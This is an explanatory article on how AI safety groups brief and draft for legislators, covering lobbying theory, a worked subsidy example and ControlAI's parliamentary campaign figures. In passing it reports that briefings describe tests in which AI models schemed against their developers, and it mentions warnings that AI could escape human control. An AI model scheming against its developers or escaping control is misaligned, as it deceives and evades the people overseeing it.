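# How AI safety groups act as unpaid staff for legislators

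## Why legislators need outside help on AI, and who offers it

AI safety groups are organisations that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, which range from misuse by criminals to a loss of human control over the systems. Since about 2023, much of their work has moved into legislatures. They explain the technology to legislators and their aides, draft bills, help overcome objections to them, and sometimes pay for specialists to work in legislators' offices. Most are advocacy groups, which persuade or help legislators to adopt the policies they favour.

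Legislating on AI is hard without technical advice. Anyone writing a bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, has to define which systems it covers, usually by the computing power or money used to train them. A badly set threshold could include university laboratories or exclude every developer. They must also decide what developers have to test, what counts as a serious incident and who receives the report. The US Congress must also decide on preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

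### How a legislator's office works

Each member of the US House of Representatives has a personal staff divided between Washington and the home district. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the entries in the House telephone directory and found an average of 15 people per office, about eight in Washington and seven in the district. Federal law caps each member's staff at 18 permanent employees, plus up to four in part-time or similarly limited posts. District staff spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and the median district has about 743,000 people (Committee on House Administration, 2021). Some of the Washington staff handle scheduling, press and mail. The few who handle legislation divide all of public policy among themselves, so one aide may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology.

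Senators have more help. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, found that senators' offices employed 4,162 people in 2022, 2,507 of them in Washington. That is about 42 per senator, including 25 in Washington. In both chambers, subject specialists tend to work for committees, but Petersen found that House committee staff fell from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023, with most of the drop in 1995.

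Legislative staffing varies far more among the American states than between the two chambers of Congress. In 2021, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) placed only California, New York and Pennsylvania in its top band, with between 2,000 and 3,000 legislative staff each. Together they employed nearly a quarter of all state legislative staff in the country. California's lower house had nearly 1,300 people on its payroll in February 2017, according to *Assembly Staff Statistics (February 2017)* (Vassar, 2017). Excluding the 80 members themselves, that is about 15 employees per member, counting committee and administrative staff. Vermont, by contrast, had fewer than 100 staff even during the session, for a legislature of 180 members, and North Dakota had only 32 year-round employees (NCSL, 2009). Those two figures are old, but the gap is too wide for modest growth to have closed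 it. Legislators in such states mostly hold other jobs and have few or no personal aides.

British parliamentarians also work with small teams. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* puts the typical size at two to five people. This is an unofficial estimate by García Martínez, who leads the parliamentary work of the advocacy group ControlAI and has sat in many of these offices.

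Few of these people write legal text. Legislatures employ lawyers for that, usually in a central, politically neutral office such as the Legislative Counsel in California or the Bill Drafting Commission in New York. The trade blog GovBuddy (2026) describes both offices as turning an idea into statute. In a small legislature, the same lawyers may also explain the text they draft. Vermont Legislature records for 11 March 2026 list Maria Royle, of its Office of Legislative Counsel, to walk a House committee through the third version of a bill before the vote. Drafting lawyers need instructions. They can write a clear duty to report incidents, but someone else has to decide which incidents must be reported, by which companies and how soon. A generalist aide with a dozen other subjects is badly placed to make those decisions.

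California has one of the largest legislative staffs in the country, but outside groups still helped write its AI safety bills, so staff size alone does not explain the demand for help.

### What congressional staff said they lacked

The most widely quoted evidence of the shortage is a 2016 survey of senior staff in both chambers by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan body that advises congressional offices on management. *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017) reports that 81 percent considered access to "high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise within the legislative branch" very important, and 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. People who cite the survey usually omit that another 44 percent were somewhat satisfied. The foundation received 184 responses, and about 130 people answered this question.

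Time was even scarcer. Two thirds of the respondents thought it very important that members have adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on legislation, but only 6 percent were very satisfied that they did. Goldschmidt also found that no staff position in a personal or committee office had a median tenure above four years, so an office that trains an aide in AI policy can expect to lose that aide fairly soon.

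The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship* reports that the share of staffers who were very satisfied with their access to expertise was 12 percent in 2022 and 32 percent in late 2023. It would be rash to infer a trend from these and the earlier figure. The later survey, reported in *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024), had 138 respondents from some 2,700 invitations, a response rate of 5 percent. The foundation had also slightly changed its questions since 2016, and for the later survey it removed neutral and "don't know" answers before calculating percentages, which tends to raise them.

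As the question was worded, staff were asking for neutral experts on Congress's own payroll, whereas an advocacy group offers outside expertise and takes a position. The survey is good evidence of a gap in expertise, but it is not evidence that staff wanted advocates to fill it.

Advocates and companies both advise legislators who lack expert staff. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school that campaigns for more scientific staff in Congress, argues that thin staffing pushes members towards outside advice, much of which reflects an ideology or comes from industries with a stake in the outcome. It cites the "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras on the US border, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011. Congress apparently relied on assurances from Boeing, the contractor, that the technology was proven, but the fence did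 not work. The Brennan Center sees the same danger in Congress's dependence on technology companies to explain AI.

### Four kinds of help

The most common form of help is the briefing, a meeting in which a group explains an issue to a legislator or an aide, often ending with a request. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings with members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures and their teams. García Martínez briefed them on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and asked them to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

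A draft bill goes further, because the office can introduce it. In California, an outside group can formally back a bill and help write and promote it. That group is called the bill's sponsor, and the legislator who introduces the bill is called its author. Senator Scott Wiener was the author of SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project. Elsewhere, a group may circulate a model bill, a ready-made text for many legislatures to use.

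Groups also provide fellows, who work in a public office for a fixed period while an outside body pays or arranges their salaries. The practice is much older than the current concern with AI, and the Brennan Center for Justice points to established programs run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and by TechCongress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship with AI policy as a main subject and has placed fellows in congressional offices.

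Once a bill is moving, a legislator's office needs help with negotiation. Opponents propose new wording at short notice, and somebody has to work out what it would remove, who would accept it and who would withdraw their support. In the summer of 2025, the US Senate debated a provision to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode campaigned against it while its backers revised the terms, including a late compromise that would have halved the period. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general, governors and child-safety campaigners had also fought it, so the vote cannot be attributed to the safety groups, but the episode shows that this work involves reading each new version quickly and telling offices what is wrong with it.

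### Who the suppliers are

The groups differ a good deal in what they want, and the differences matter to an office deciding whose help to take.

ControlAI, which works in Britain and the United States, seeks a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which it says could lead to human extinction. It reports having briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, has similar aims and a broader programme. It organised the 2023 open letter calling on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and a 2025 statement in favour of banning superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

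Several other groups focus on rules for companies that continue to build frontier models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, wants government to guard against catastrophic and national-security risks. It sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Encode, which began as a student organisation, also sponsored the bill, and it works on deepfakes and harm to children as well. The Secure AI Project, which is smaller and has a narrower focus, promotes state laws that require large developers to publish safety plans, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington for federal safeguards and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes federal preemption that would remove state laws without replacing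 them.

Unlike the other groups, Horizon recruits and trains people with technical knowledge for government work and says it takes no positions on policy. It still aims to get more such people into government, though that goal is less specific than a ban or a reporting rule.

AI companies and other organizations offer these services too. AI companies brief legislators constantly, and García Martínez cites the strength of their lobbying as a reason for safety groups to show up in person. Companies also supply text. In July 2024 the AI developer Anthropic sent Wiener detailed amendments to SB 1047, and Wiener adopted several of them. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which has long supplied model bills to conservative state lawmakers, offers legislators who want less regulation a "Right to Compute Act" that would narrow the grounds on which a state may restrict the use of computing.

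### How far the groups are "unpaid staff"

AI safety groups act as unpaid staff when they read technical papers, prepare questions for a hearing or compare two versions of a clause. If no outsider does this work, an overstretched aide does it or it does not get done. Political scientists call this kind of help a legislative subsidy, because it lets an office do more on an issue than its own resources allow. In a comment that Goldschmidt printed in 2024, a Democratic legislative director in the Senate complained that overloaded staff seek "compromised assistance from private sector entities with conflicted interests". The complaint was about business, but a nonprofit with a fixed goal can also have interests that conflict with those of the office it is helping.

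The phrase "unpaid staff" is misleading because legislators don't control advocacy groups. Legislators choose what their real staff work on and can dismiss them. An advocacy group picks its own subject, answers to its board and donors, and can take its work elsewhere if the office disagrees. ControlAI says openly that it will not support policies, such as moratoriums on AI data centres, that leave the extinction risk from superintelligence untouched. A legislator who wanted such a moratorium would have to find other help. Donors pay for the group's work, so it is free only to the office. Fellows are a mixed case because they take daily instructions from the office, but an outside body pays or arranges their salaries.

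Because the helpers have aims of their own, an office needs to judge the quality of the policy separately from its own independence. Policy quality depends on whether the text does what its supporters say, whether it is clear and enforceable, and whether anyone has examined its costs and the alternatives. An office is independent if it can check, change or refuse what it is given and answer for the result as its own decision.

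A bill can be well drafted even if the legislator's office did not judge it independently, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a group supplies a sound clause on incident reporting, but the aide who receives it cannot tell a committee why the deadline is 15 days and not 30. The office has taken the clause on trust. A legislator who goes through the same draft line by line, throws out half of it and insists on a threshold that no regulator could measure has stayed fully independent but written a bad law.

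## What an office gains and gives up when it accepts help

An aide who takes a well-drafted clause on trust saves the office several days' work, without any bribery or deception. Whether the office gives something up depends on how outside help works, which political scientists disagree about. In the exchange model, lobbyists trade something of value, usually campaign money, for votes or effort. In the persuasion model, they give legislators information that changes their beliefs. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) proposes a different account, in which lobbyists mostly don't try to change legislators' views and instead give free help to those who already agree with them.

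### Where the older models fall short

Interest groups give most of their campaign money to legislators who already agree with them. If they were buying votes, they would spend most on undecided legislators. The sums are also oddly small for buying votes. Hall and Deardorff cite Stratmann's research on American farm bills, in which agricultural groups appeared to win votes by raising their contributions by $180 during the 1985 debate and $130 during the 1990 one. A trade of money for votes would be hard to enforce, since neither side can go to court if the other takes the benefit and does nothing. This exchange model also doesn't explain why a legislator would meet with a group that has no money to give. The Cato Institute and the Center for Science in the Public Interest lobby regularly, yet few nonprofits of their type have a political action committee, the body through which American interest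 groups contribute to campaigns.

The persuasion model easily explains that access, because information is useful whoever brings it. It has more trouble explaining whom lobbyists choose to approach. A lobbyist who wants to change minds should seek out legislators who are open to persuasion, but Bauer, Pool and Dexter found in their 1963 book on American trade policy that lobbyists concentrated on firm supporters, for whom they acted as "service bureaus". Later surveys found the same tendency. Austen-Smith and Wright tried to reconcile it with the persuasion model by arguing that groups lobby their friends to counter what the other side is telling them. If so, wavering friends should get far more attention than safe ones, but Hall and Deardorff think the evidence points the other way. A lobbyist's long policy report is useful to someone who has to write an amendment, but they also doubt that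 a legislator who only has to vote yes or no needs one, since party whips, colleagues and committee staff already offer cues.

### How a legislative subsidy works

Hall and Deardorff make five assumptions. Legislators must work to influence policy, by writing amendments, building support and negotiating; only voting takes little effort. Their time, staff and expertise are scarce. They care about several policies. They care about some more than others. Lobbyists are specialists who follow a few issues and know them better than legislators' offices do.

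A standard economics graph can show the office's trade-off, with progress on one issue, say AI, on the horizontal axis and progress on everything else on the vertical axis. The office can reach only the combinations on or below a downward-sloping budget line, because its effort is limited and an hour spent on AI can't be spent on health or transport. The office's position on the line depends on how much progress elsewhere the legislator would give up for a little more on AI. A lobbyist who buys or persuades is trying to change that willingness. A lobbyist who subsidises leaves it unchanged and moves the line outwards, so the legislator can do more.

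The subsidy consists of policy analysis, political intelligence and labour. Hall and Deardorff quote a senator in a 1960 study who said lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would take hours to learn by reading. Political intelligence includes head counts, procedural advice and warnings of how other players will react, and is especially useful to a legislator steering a bill.

How much of this help goes to the group's own issue depends on the form it takes. If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech that the legislator had already decided to give, staff can spend the time they save on anything. Economists call this a simple grant. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2018) mentions a similar case, in which lobbyists for the drug company Genentech gave talking points to 42 House members, split evenly between the parties, who entered them in the Congressional Record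 with few or no changes.

Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because the help produces results only in proportion to the work the legislator's own office puts in. A lobbyist may have a good idea for an amendment, but only a legislator can introduce it, and an aide has to drop other work to settle the details, write the speech and find support among colleagues. Matched help reduces the effort the office needs to make progress on the group's issue, relative to other issues. On the graph, the budget line swings outwards along the AI axis instead of shifting in parallel.

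The appendix models progress on the issue as *r* × (*e* + *g* + *m* × *e*), where *e* is the office's own effort, *g* is the help it receives regardless of that effort, *m* is the help it receives per unit of its own effort, and *r* is its productivity. Setting *m* to zero gives the simple grant, and setting *g* to zero gives the matching grant.

From this, Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will help their allies, especially the strongest and most productive ones, such as committee leaders with professional staff and control over the agenda. They will leave opponents alone, since they cannot reduce the hours an opponent's office has to work with. They will seldom help the uncommitted, who may waste the help. Lobbying will lead allies to give more speeches, write more letters and offer more amendments, but need not change any votes. Groups without campaign money will get access because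 their research is useful, and legislators will often contact them first.

Under this theory, a group also has much less reason to deceive a legislator, because it gains nothing by misleading someone who is working towards the same end. This depends on the legislator knowing what the group wants. Hall and Deardorff say that this is seldom difficult, since most groups have a public record of testimony and reports. It is harder with AI safety groups, because several are only a few years old, and a busy aide may not know that one group offering a briefing wants incident reports while another wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Hall and Deardorff also concede that a group and a legislator can share an objective but differ over a particular policy, and the group may then be tempted to slant the facts.

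### A worked example

The following figures are this reference's own illustration. An office has 100 hours, and each unit of progress on any subject takes 10 hours. The legislator has what economists call Cobb-Douglas preferences, so the office always devotes a fixed share of its resources to each kind of work, here 30 percent to AI and 70 percent to everything else. Without help, it makes 3 units of progress on AI and 7 on other work.

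A group now matches every hour the office spends on AI with one of its own, so a unit of progress on AI takes 5 hours of the office's time instead of 10. The office still spends 30 hours on AI and the group adds 30, which produces 6 units of progress on AI and 7 on the office's other issues.

If the group instead hands over the same 30 hours as finished AI work and asks for nothing in return, the office has the equivalent of 130 hours. It wants 30 percent of them, or 39, to go into AI. Since the group has supplied 30, staff need to add only 9 and can move 21 of their own hours to other subjects. Progress comes to 3.9 units on AI and 9.1 elsewhere, so most of the gift supports work that the group may not care about.

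A lukewarm office, which puts only 5 percent of its hours into AI, responds differently.

| | No help | Each AI hour matched | 30 hours unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen office (30 percent on AI) | 3 on AI, 7 on other work | 6 on AI, 7 on other work | 3.9 on AI, 9.1 on other work |
| Lukewarm office (5 percent on AI) | 0.5 on AI, 9.5 on other work | 1 on AI, 9.5 on other work | 3 on AI, 10 on other work |

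When the group matches an office's hours on AI, progress on AI rises by 3 units in the keen office but only 0.5 in the lukewarm one, which spends 5 hours and so gets 5 from the group. Unmatched help adds more in the lukewarm office than in the keen one. With the group's 30 hours included, the lukewarm office has 130 hours and would like to spend 6.5 of them on AI, but it cannot use the group's AI work for anything else. Its own staff stop working on AI, and progress on AI still rises by 2.5 units, compared with 0.9 in the keen office.

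The prediction that allies get the help therefore depends on the matching assumption, except when unmatched gifts are small. An unmatched gift of up to about 7 hours still yields more in the keen office, because the lukewarm office responds by withdrawing the few hours it was spending. Each matched hour from the group adds a tenth of a unit in either office, so matched help yields more in the keen office only because that office takes up more hours.

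Hall and Deardorff have a good reason for assuming that an office must match a group's help with its own effort. The lukewarm office gets its 3 units only if AI policy can advance without any of the office's time, and an analysis that nobody reads advances nothing. But some tasks need much less of that time than others. An aide can put a group's question to a witness after a few minutes' reading, whereas taking a bill through committee occupies an aide for months. For the lighter tasks, a group may do well to help offices that aren't already its allies.

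The two forms of help also affect the office's independence differently. In the keen office with matched help, staff put in half of the 60 hours and should be able to explain what they produced. With unmatched help, they put in 9 of the 39 hours. In the lukewarm office, staff do none of the AI work, although the legislator has six times as much of it to show as before.

### The clean-air test

The most direct test of the theory concerns legislators' oversight of government agencies. Hall and Miler's *What Happens After the Alarm?* (2008) examines a dispute over stricter limits on smog and soot that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in late 1996. Polluting industries objected to the cost, health and environmental groups defended the plan, and both sides wanted members of the House Commerce Committee to press the agency.

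Hall and Miler asked 15 lobbyists, six for the rule and nine against, how often they had contacted each of the committee's 51 members or their staff. They then counted each member's arguments for or against the rule in hearings and letters to the EPA. To identify existing allies, they used private ratings that the health and environmental coalition had drawn up more than a month before the lobbying began.

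Both sides lobbied mainly their allies. Supporters of the rule contacted allies more than twice as often as uncommitted members. For industry the ratio was more than three to one, although it reportedly spent over $40 million on the issue and could have afforded to talk to every member.

Legislators who already agreed with the lobbyists argued more when contacted more often. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical subcommittee member with environmental sympathies made about one argument for the rule without any lobbying and almost four after 30 contacts. Among industry's allies, 30 contacts with industry raised the expected number of arguments against it from 2.5 to about four, and 80 contacts added ten. Contacts with undecided or hostile members had no detectable effect, and neither did industry's campaign contributions. In interviews, the lobbyists said they drafted questions for hearings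 and made research understandable. One recalled "panic calls" from young aides who needed something for their members to ask.

These results fit the subsidy theory well, but they come from 51 legislators in one unusually prominent dispute. Lobbyists might have concentrated on members who were going to speak up anyway. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign of it, but a sample this small gives such tests little power. Extra arguments measure effort, not success. Industry had about twice as many contacts as its opponents, but President Clinton still approved the stricter standards in June 1997.

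### When lobbyists do try to change minds

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbying sometimes involves persuasion or exchange. They expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position when the legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. They consider this combination uncommon, because most legislators' positions on most issues are hard to shift.

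That is less obviously true of AI, because many legislators have had little time to form a position on it. ControlAI, for instance, approaches lawmakers of every party and opinion, which fits persuasion better than subsidy.

A larger study gives persuasion more support than the clean-air study does. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Cameron, 2019) analysed more than 50,000 annual records of lobbying spending by interest groups in 12 American states. Groups spent more when the legislature's views were further from their own, as one would expect if hostile legislators take more convincing. But the records don't show whom the lobbyists met, so the groups might have spent the extra money lobbying their allies. Hall and Deardorff suggest that an ally may need a larger subsidy when success is less likely.

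De Figueiredo and Richter (2013) reviewed the field in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* and found a growing consensus that groups lobby both allies and legislators near the middle, and leave staunch enemies alone. So the subsidy theory is right about much of lobbying, but not all of it. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) explain in *Empirical Models of Lobbying* that lobbying is hard to measure accurately because researchers can count payments but can rarely observe what someone told a legislator or how biased it was. They also report that researchers have not settled whether lobbying on balance helps or harms the public.

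### Whose work gets dropped

At first, the subsidy theory seems to show that accepting help leaves a legislator independent. Under it, the legislator already wanted the result, owes nobody a vote, and can decline the help. Hall and Deardorff argue in favour of such help that members of Congress cannot vigorously represent all their constituents on every issue, and that lobbyists give them more resources to do so.

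When an aide works with a lobbyist, another task goes undone, and usually nobody in the office knows which task it was, how long it would have taken or whom it would have helped. As Hall and Deardorff put it, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." This hurts people whose concerns no well-funded group brings to the office. De Figueiredo and Richter report that companies and trade associations account for more than 84 percent of what interest groups spend on federal lobbying, while membership groups devoted to an issue or ideology account for about 2 percent.

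Matched help, the kind that keeps staff involved, can make this worse. In the worked example, the office's other work held steady at 7 units because the example assumes Cobb-Douglas preferences. A legislator who is more willing to trade progress on one subject for another will cut other work when help reduces the effort that AI work takes.

### True information, worse priorities

Accurate help can also lead to worse policy. In *Informational lobbying and agenda distortion*, Cotton and Dellis (2015) model this with groups that give no money and cannot lie or hide evidence, and a legislator who wants what the voters want. But the legislator can pass only one reform, and voters do not reward the effort of looking into an issue.

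In their numerical example, one of two issues is three times as important as the other. Each proposed reform has a 40 percent chance of being better than the status quo. Investigating an issue takes effort equal to 1 for the legislator, on a scale where getting the policy right is worth 3 on the major issue and 1 on the minor one. Without groups, the legislator investigates the major issue, since a 40 percent chance of gaining 3 is worth 1.2, and passes that reform if it proves good. Policy on the minor issue stays as it is. Voters can expect a benefit of 3.6.

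Now a group investigates the minor issue and shares what it finds. If the minor reform is bad, the legislator goes on to the major issue as before. If it is good, the legislator would have to give up a proven reform to pass the major one. Investigating the major issue could now gain at most 2, and a 40 percent chance of 2 is worth only 0.8, too little to justify the effort. So the legislator passes the minor reform and never investigates the major issue. The expected benefit to voters falls to 3.52.

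The group concerned with the major issue could prevent this by supplying evidence too. In the example, it prefers to save its money and hope the other group's reform proves worthless.

The loss is small and appears only when investigation costs are moderate, the major issue is at least two and a half times as important as the other (with these probabilities), and the major issue's own advocates stay silent. Cotton and Dellis also study a version in which the issues matter equally but one reform looks more promising. In that version, evidence from the less promising side can lead the legislator to stop investigating. This can happen even when the legislator already leaned towards that group's reform, so lobbying a friendly legislator can do harm.

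In this model, the office loses control of its agenda. Checking the group's evidence doesn't protect against this, because everything the group told staff could be correct. A better safeguard is a record of what the office meant to look into before the group arrived.

This result is awkward to apply to AI because Cotton and Dellis assume that everyone knows which issue is more important. A sound briefing on frontier models might use up the hours an office had set aside for automated decisions about welfare benefits. A safety group would reply that the danger from frontier models is the more important issue, and in Cotton and Dellis's model, evidence on the more important issue never makes policy worse. The legislator has to decide which issue matters more, and the group asking for the time is a party to that disagreement.

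### Help that depends on the answer

Ellis and Groll model a legislator with limited resources for investigating a reform and passing it. They assume that there is a right answer, which the legislator would choose if it were known. The legislator goes ahead if the chance that the reform is right is at least 1/2 + *c*/(2*α*), where *c* is the amount of resources needed to pass it and *α* is how much the right choice matters. If *c* is 2 and *α* is 10, the threshold is 60 percent. An investigation can raise or lower the legislator's estimate of that chance, but the office doesn't have enough resources for both the investigation and the reform.

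A group with ample resources then has a reason to make up the shortfall, but only if the investigation supports its reform. A legislator who foresees this will investigate in more cases than one with a comfortable budget, and so be better informed, because the group will supply part of what the office needs to act on a favourable answer. Staff remain free to reach either conclusion, but they can see, without anybody making a threat, that the office will get no help if they find the reform wanting.

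The group's interest changes when a legislator already favours the reform, because further checking could only lose it a supporter. Ellis and Groll argue that such a group may do best to spend its own budget early, on costly research that reveals little. Once the money is gone, the legislator cannot count on a subsidy later, lacks the resources to both investigate and act, and so acts on the original belief without the evidence that might have changed it. A rough equivalent would be a group that spends everything on a glossy report and then cannot fund an independent review when a friendly office asks for one.

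Their example of heavy reliance on a supplier is the drug company Merck, which made a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Merck gave American states information, helped to draft legislation, marketed the vaccine and helped to provide it where supply fell short. Within a year, 41 states and Washington, DC, introduced the vaccination, and bills in 24 states would have made it compulsory for teenage girls. Policymakers admitted that they had relied mostly on Merck's efforts. Vaccinating against a cancer may well be good policy, but legislators who depended on the vaccine's maker for evidence, drafting and delivery were badly placed to judge whether to make it compulsory.

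### Allies as messengers

Groups can also persuade legislators indirectly. In models by Schnakenberg, in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (2017), and by Awad (2020), a group gives information to an ally, who uses it to win over less sympathetic colleagues. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, point out that a legislator with little procedural power can therefore be very valuable to a group, provided key colleagues listen to them. Hall and Deardorff allow for something similar when they describe lobbyists telling allies which members are wavering and why.

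This makes the evidence about allies harder to interpret. A lobbyist who spends most of the day with supporters may be subsidising their work or equipping them to persuade others, and the count of contacts would be the same either way. Both seem to have happened in the clean-air dispute. Lobbyists helped with hearings, and they also told Hall and Miler that they had tried to get weakly committed members to sign letters to the EPA that more active members had written.

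The ally in such a case has kept an independent view, but the colleague may be misled. Legislators tend to discount what a lobbyist tells them, but they may take the same claim at face value from a fellow member they trust. If the ally has not checked the group's analysis, any mistake in it reaches the colleague as the ally's own claim. The colleague can allow for the analysis's source only if the ally mentions it.

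## Briefing legislators on AI risk

Many legislators' offices first hear from an AI safety group when a stranger emails offering to explain AI. ControlAI has emailed members of the UK Parliament this way since late 2024 and has written about the results in detail. In a 2026 evaluation, lgonza and a co-author divide the campaign into five steps: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

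### From the first email to the request

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025). That was slow, and writing to those without a known interest worked better than expected. García Martínez kept writing to people who had not replied, since a reply often depends on an email being at the top of the inbox on the right day. When García Martínez remembered, each meeting ended with a request for an introduction to a colleague.

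By February 2026 this had led to 140 first briefings. Parliamentarians took part in 126 of them, and the other 14 were with staff alone. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. Most of those briefed by May 2025 knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

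A first briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two advisers usually attend. García Martínez likes to open with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The parliamentarian gets the list of signatories to read. García Martínez says this is because an adviser at a campaign group lacks the standing to make such a claim alone.

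The advisers then explain that AI is "grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from large amounts of data, and its developers cannot tell by inspecting it why it behaves as it does. The advisers also hand out newspaper articles, describe tests in which models schemed against their developers, and cite a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 percent wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release.

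Another argument is that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft do. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, but García Martínez believes that nobody can develop superintelligence safely. If so, requiring developers to prove safety first would amount to a ban. A parliamentarian who likes the comparison may be imagining an ordinary licensing system instead.

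One parliamentarian stopped a briefing halfway to ask what a single member could do, and García Martínez has raised practical steps earlier ever since. The main request is that members support a short campaign statement. It cites the 2023 warning, welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine, and states that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It ends by calling on the UK to keep its earlier promise of "binding regulation" for the most powerful systems, to secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks.

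### After the signature

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because signing early seemed riskier. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less work, though some later signatories may have relied on a colleague's word instead of checking the group's claims. lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which they think produced between five and ten signatures.

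ControlAI also holds follow-up meetings to advise on specific initiatives, and some supporters have gone on to act in Parliament. In December 2025, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. The House of Lords discussed it in two debates in January 2026, one about an international moratorium. A supporter of the campaign then drafted an amendment on emergency shutdown powers with ControlAI's input, and a group of MPs proposed it in March.

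### Results up to November 2026

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers did the parliamentary work. Accounts differ on how long it took. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and systematic outreach to November, while lgonza and the co-author count from December.

The reported conversion rate is about 48.5 percent, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported in May 2025. The rate covers politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign. It leaves out people who signed by email or before their meeting began, and those who never agreed to meet. Applied to the roughly 160 meetings held by then, the rate gives only about 78 signatories, compared with the actual total of 125. Unless many meetings included several parliamentarians, a good share of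 the 125 signed by another route.

In Canada, Samuel Buteau runs the campaign almost alone. He posted a retrospective, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, on 27 November 2026 under the name Ishual (2026). It reports that more than 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, have each been briefed for at least half an hour since July 2025. The Canadian statement became public in June 2026, and over 40 parliamentarians now support it. ControlAI has also given evidence to two Senate and two House of Commons committees.

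The American figures are for meetings rather than endorsements. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026.

AI was also in the news for other reasons. García Martínez attributes part of the interest to sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers demanded new rules in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could escape human control. The argument soon reached Canada, where BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) set out the country's position. ControlAI was collecting Canadian signatures at the time, so its November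 total partly reflects events it did not cause.

### How the campaign compares with others

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and a co-author chose eight well-known and relatively successful British campaigns that varied in method, size and political setting. They compared how many supporters each campaign recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on it. They also considered starting advantages, such as founders with parliamentary connections, public support or celebrity backers, and found that ControlAI had none of them.

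The evaluators declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluation recommends more funding for ControlAI.

The table uses the evaluation's totals. The last two columns divide them by years and by staff.

| Campaign and starting year | Supporters | Time | Parliamentary staff | Per year | Per staff member per year |
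|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill (2020) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, EU referendum (2011) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, climate law (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 17 | 8–33 |
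| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | over 130 MPs at peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, international development (1986) | over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | 12 months | unknown | not comparable | not comparable |

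ControlAI's lead depends on counting peers and devolved members as well as MPs, whereas the People's Pledge figure includes only MPs. About half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories were MPs, so it had recruited roughly 46 MPs, or about 35 a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge. If ControlAI's campaign began in September 2024, its overall rate drops from 94 a year to 75. Zero Hour may have been more efficient per staff member, depending on whether it had one or two people on parliamentary work.

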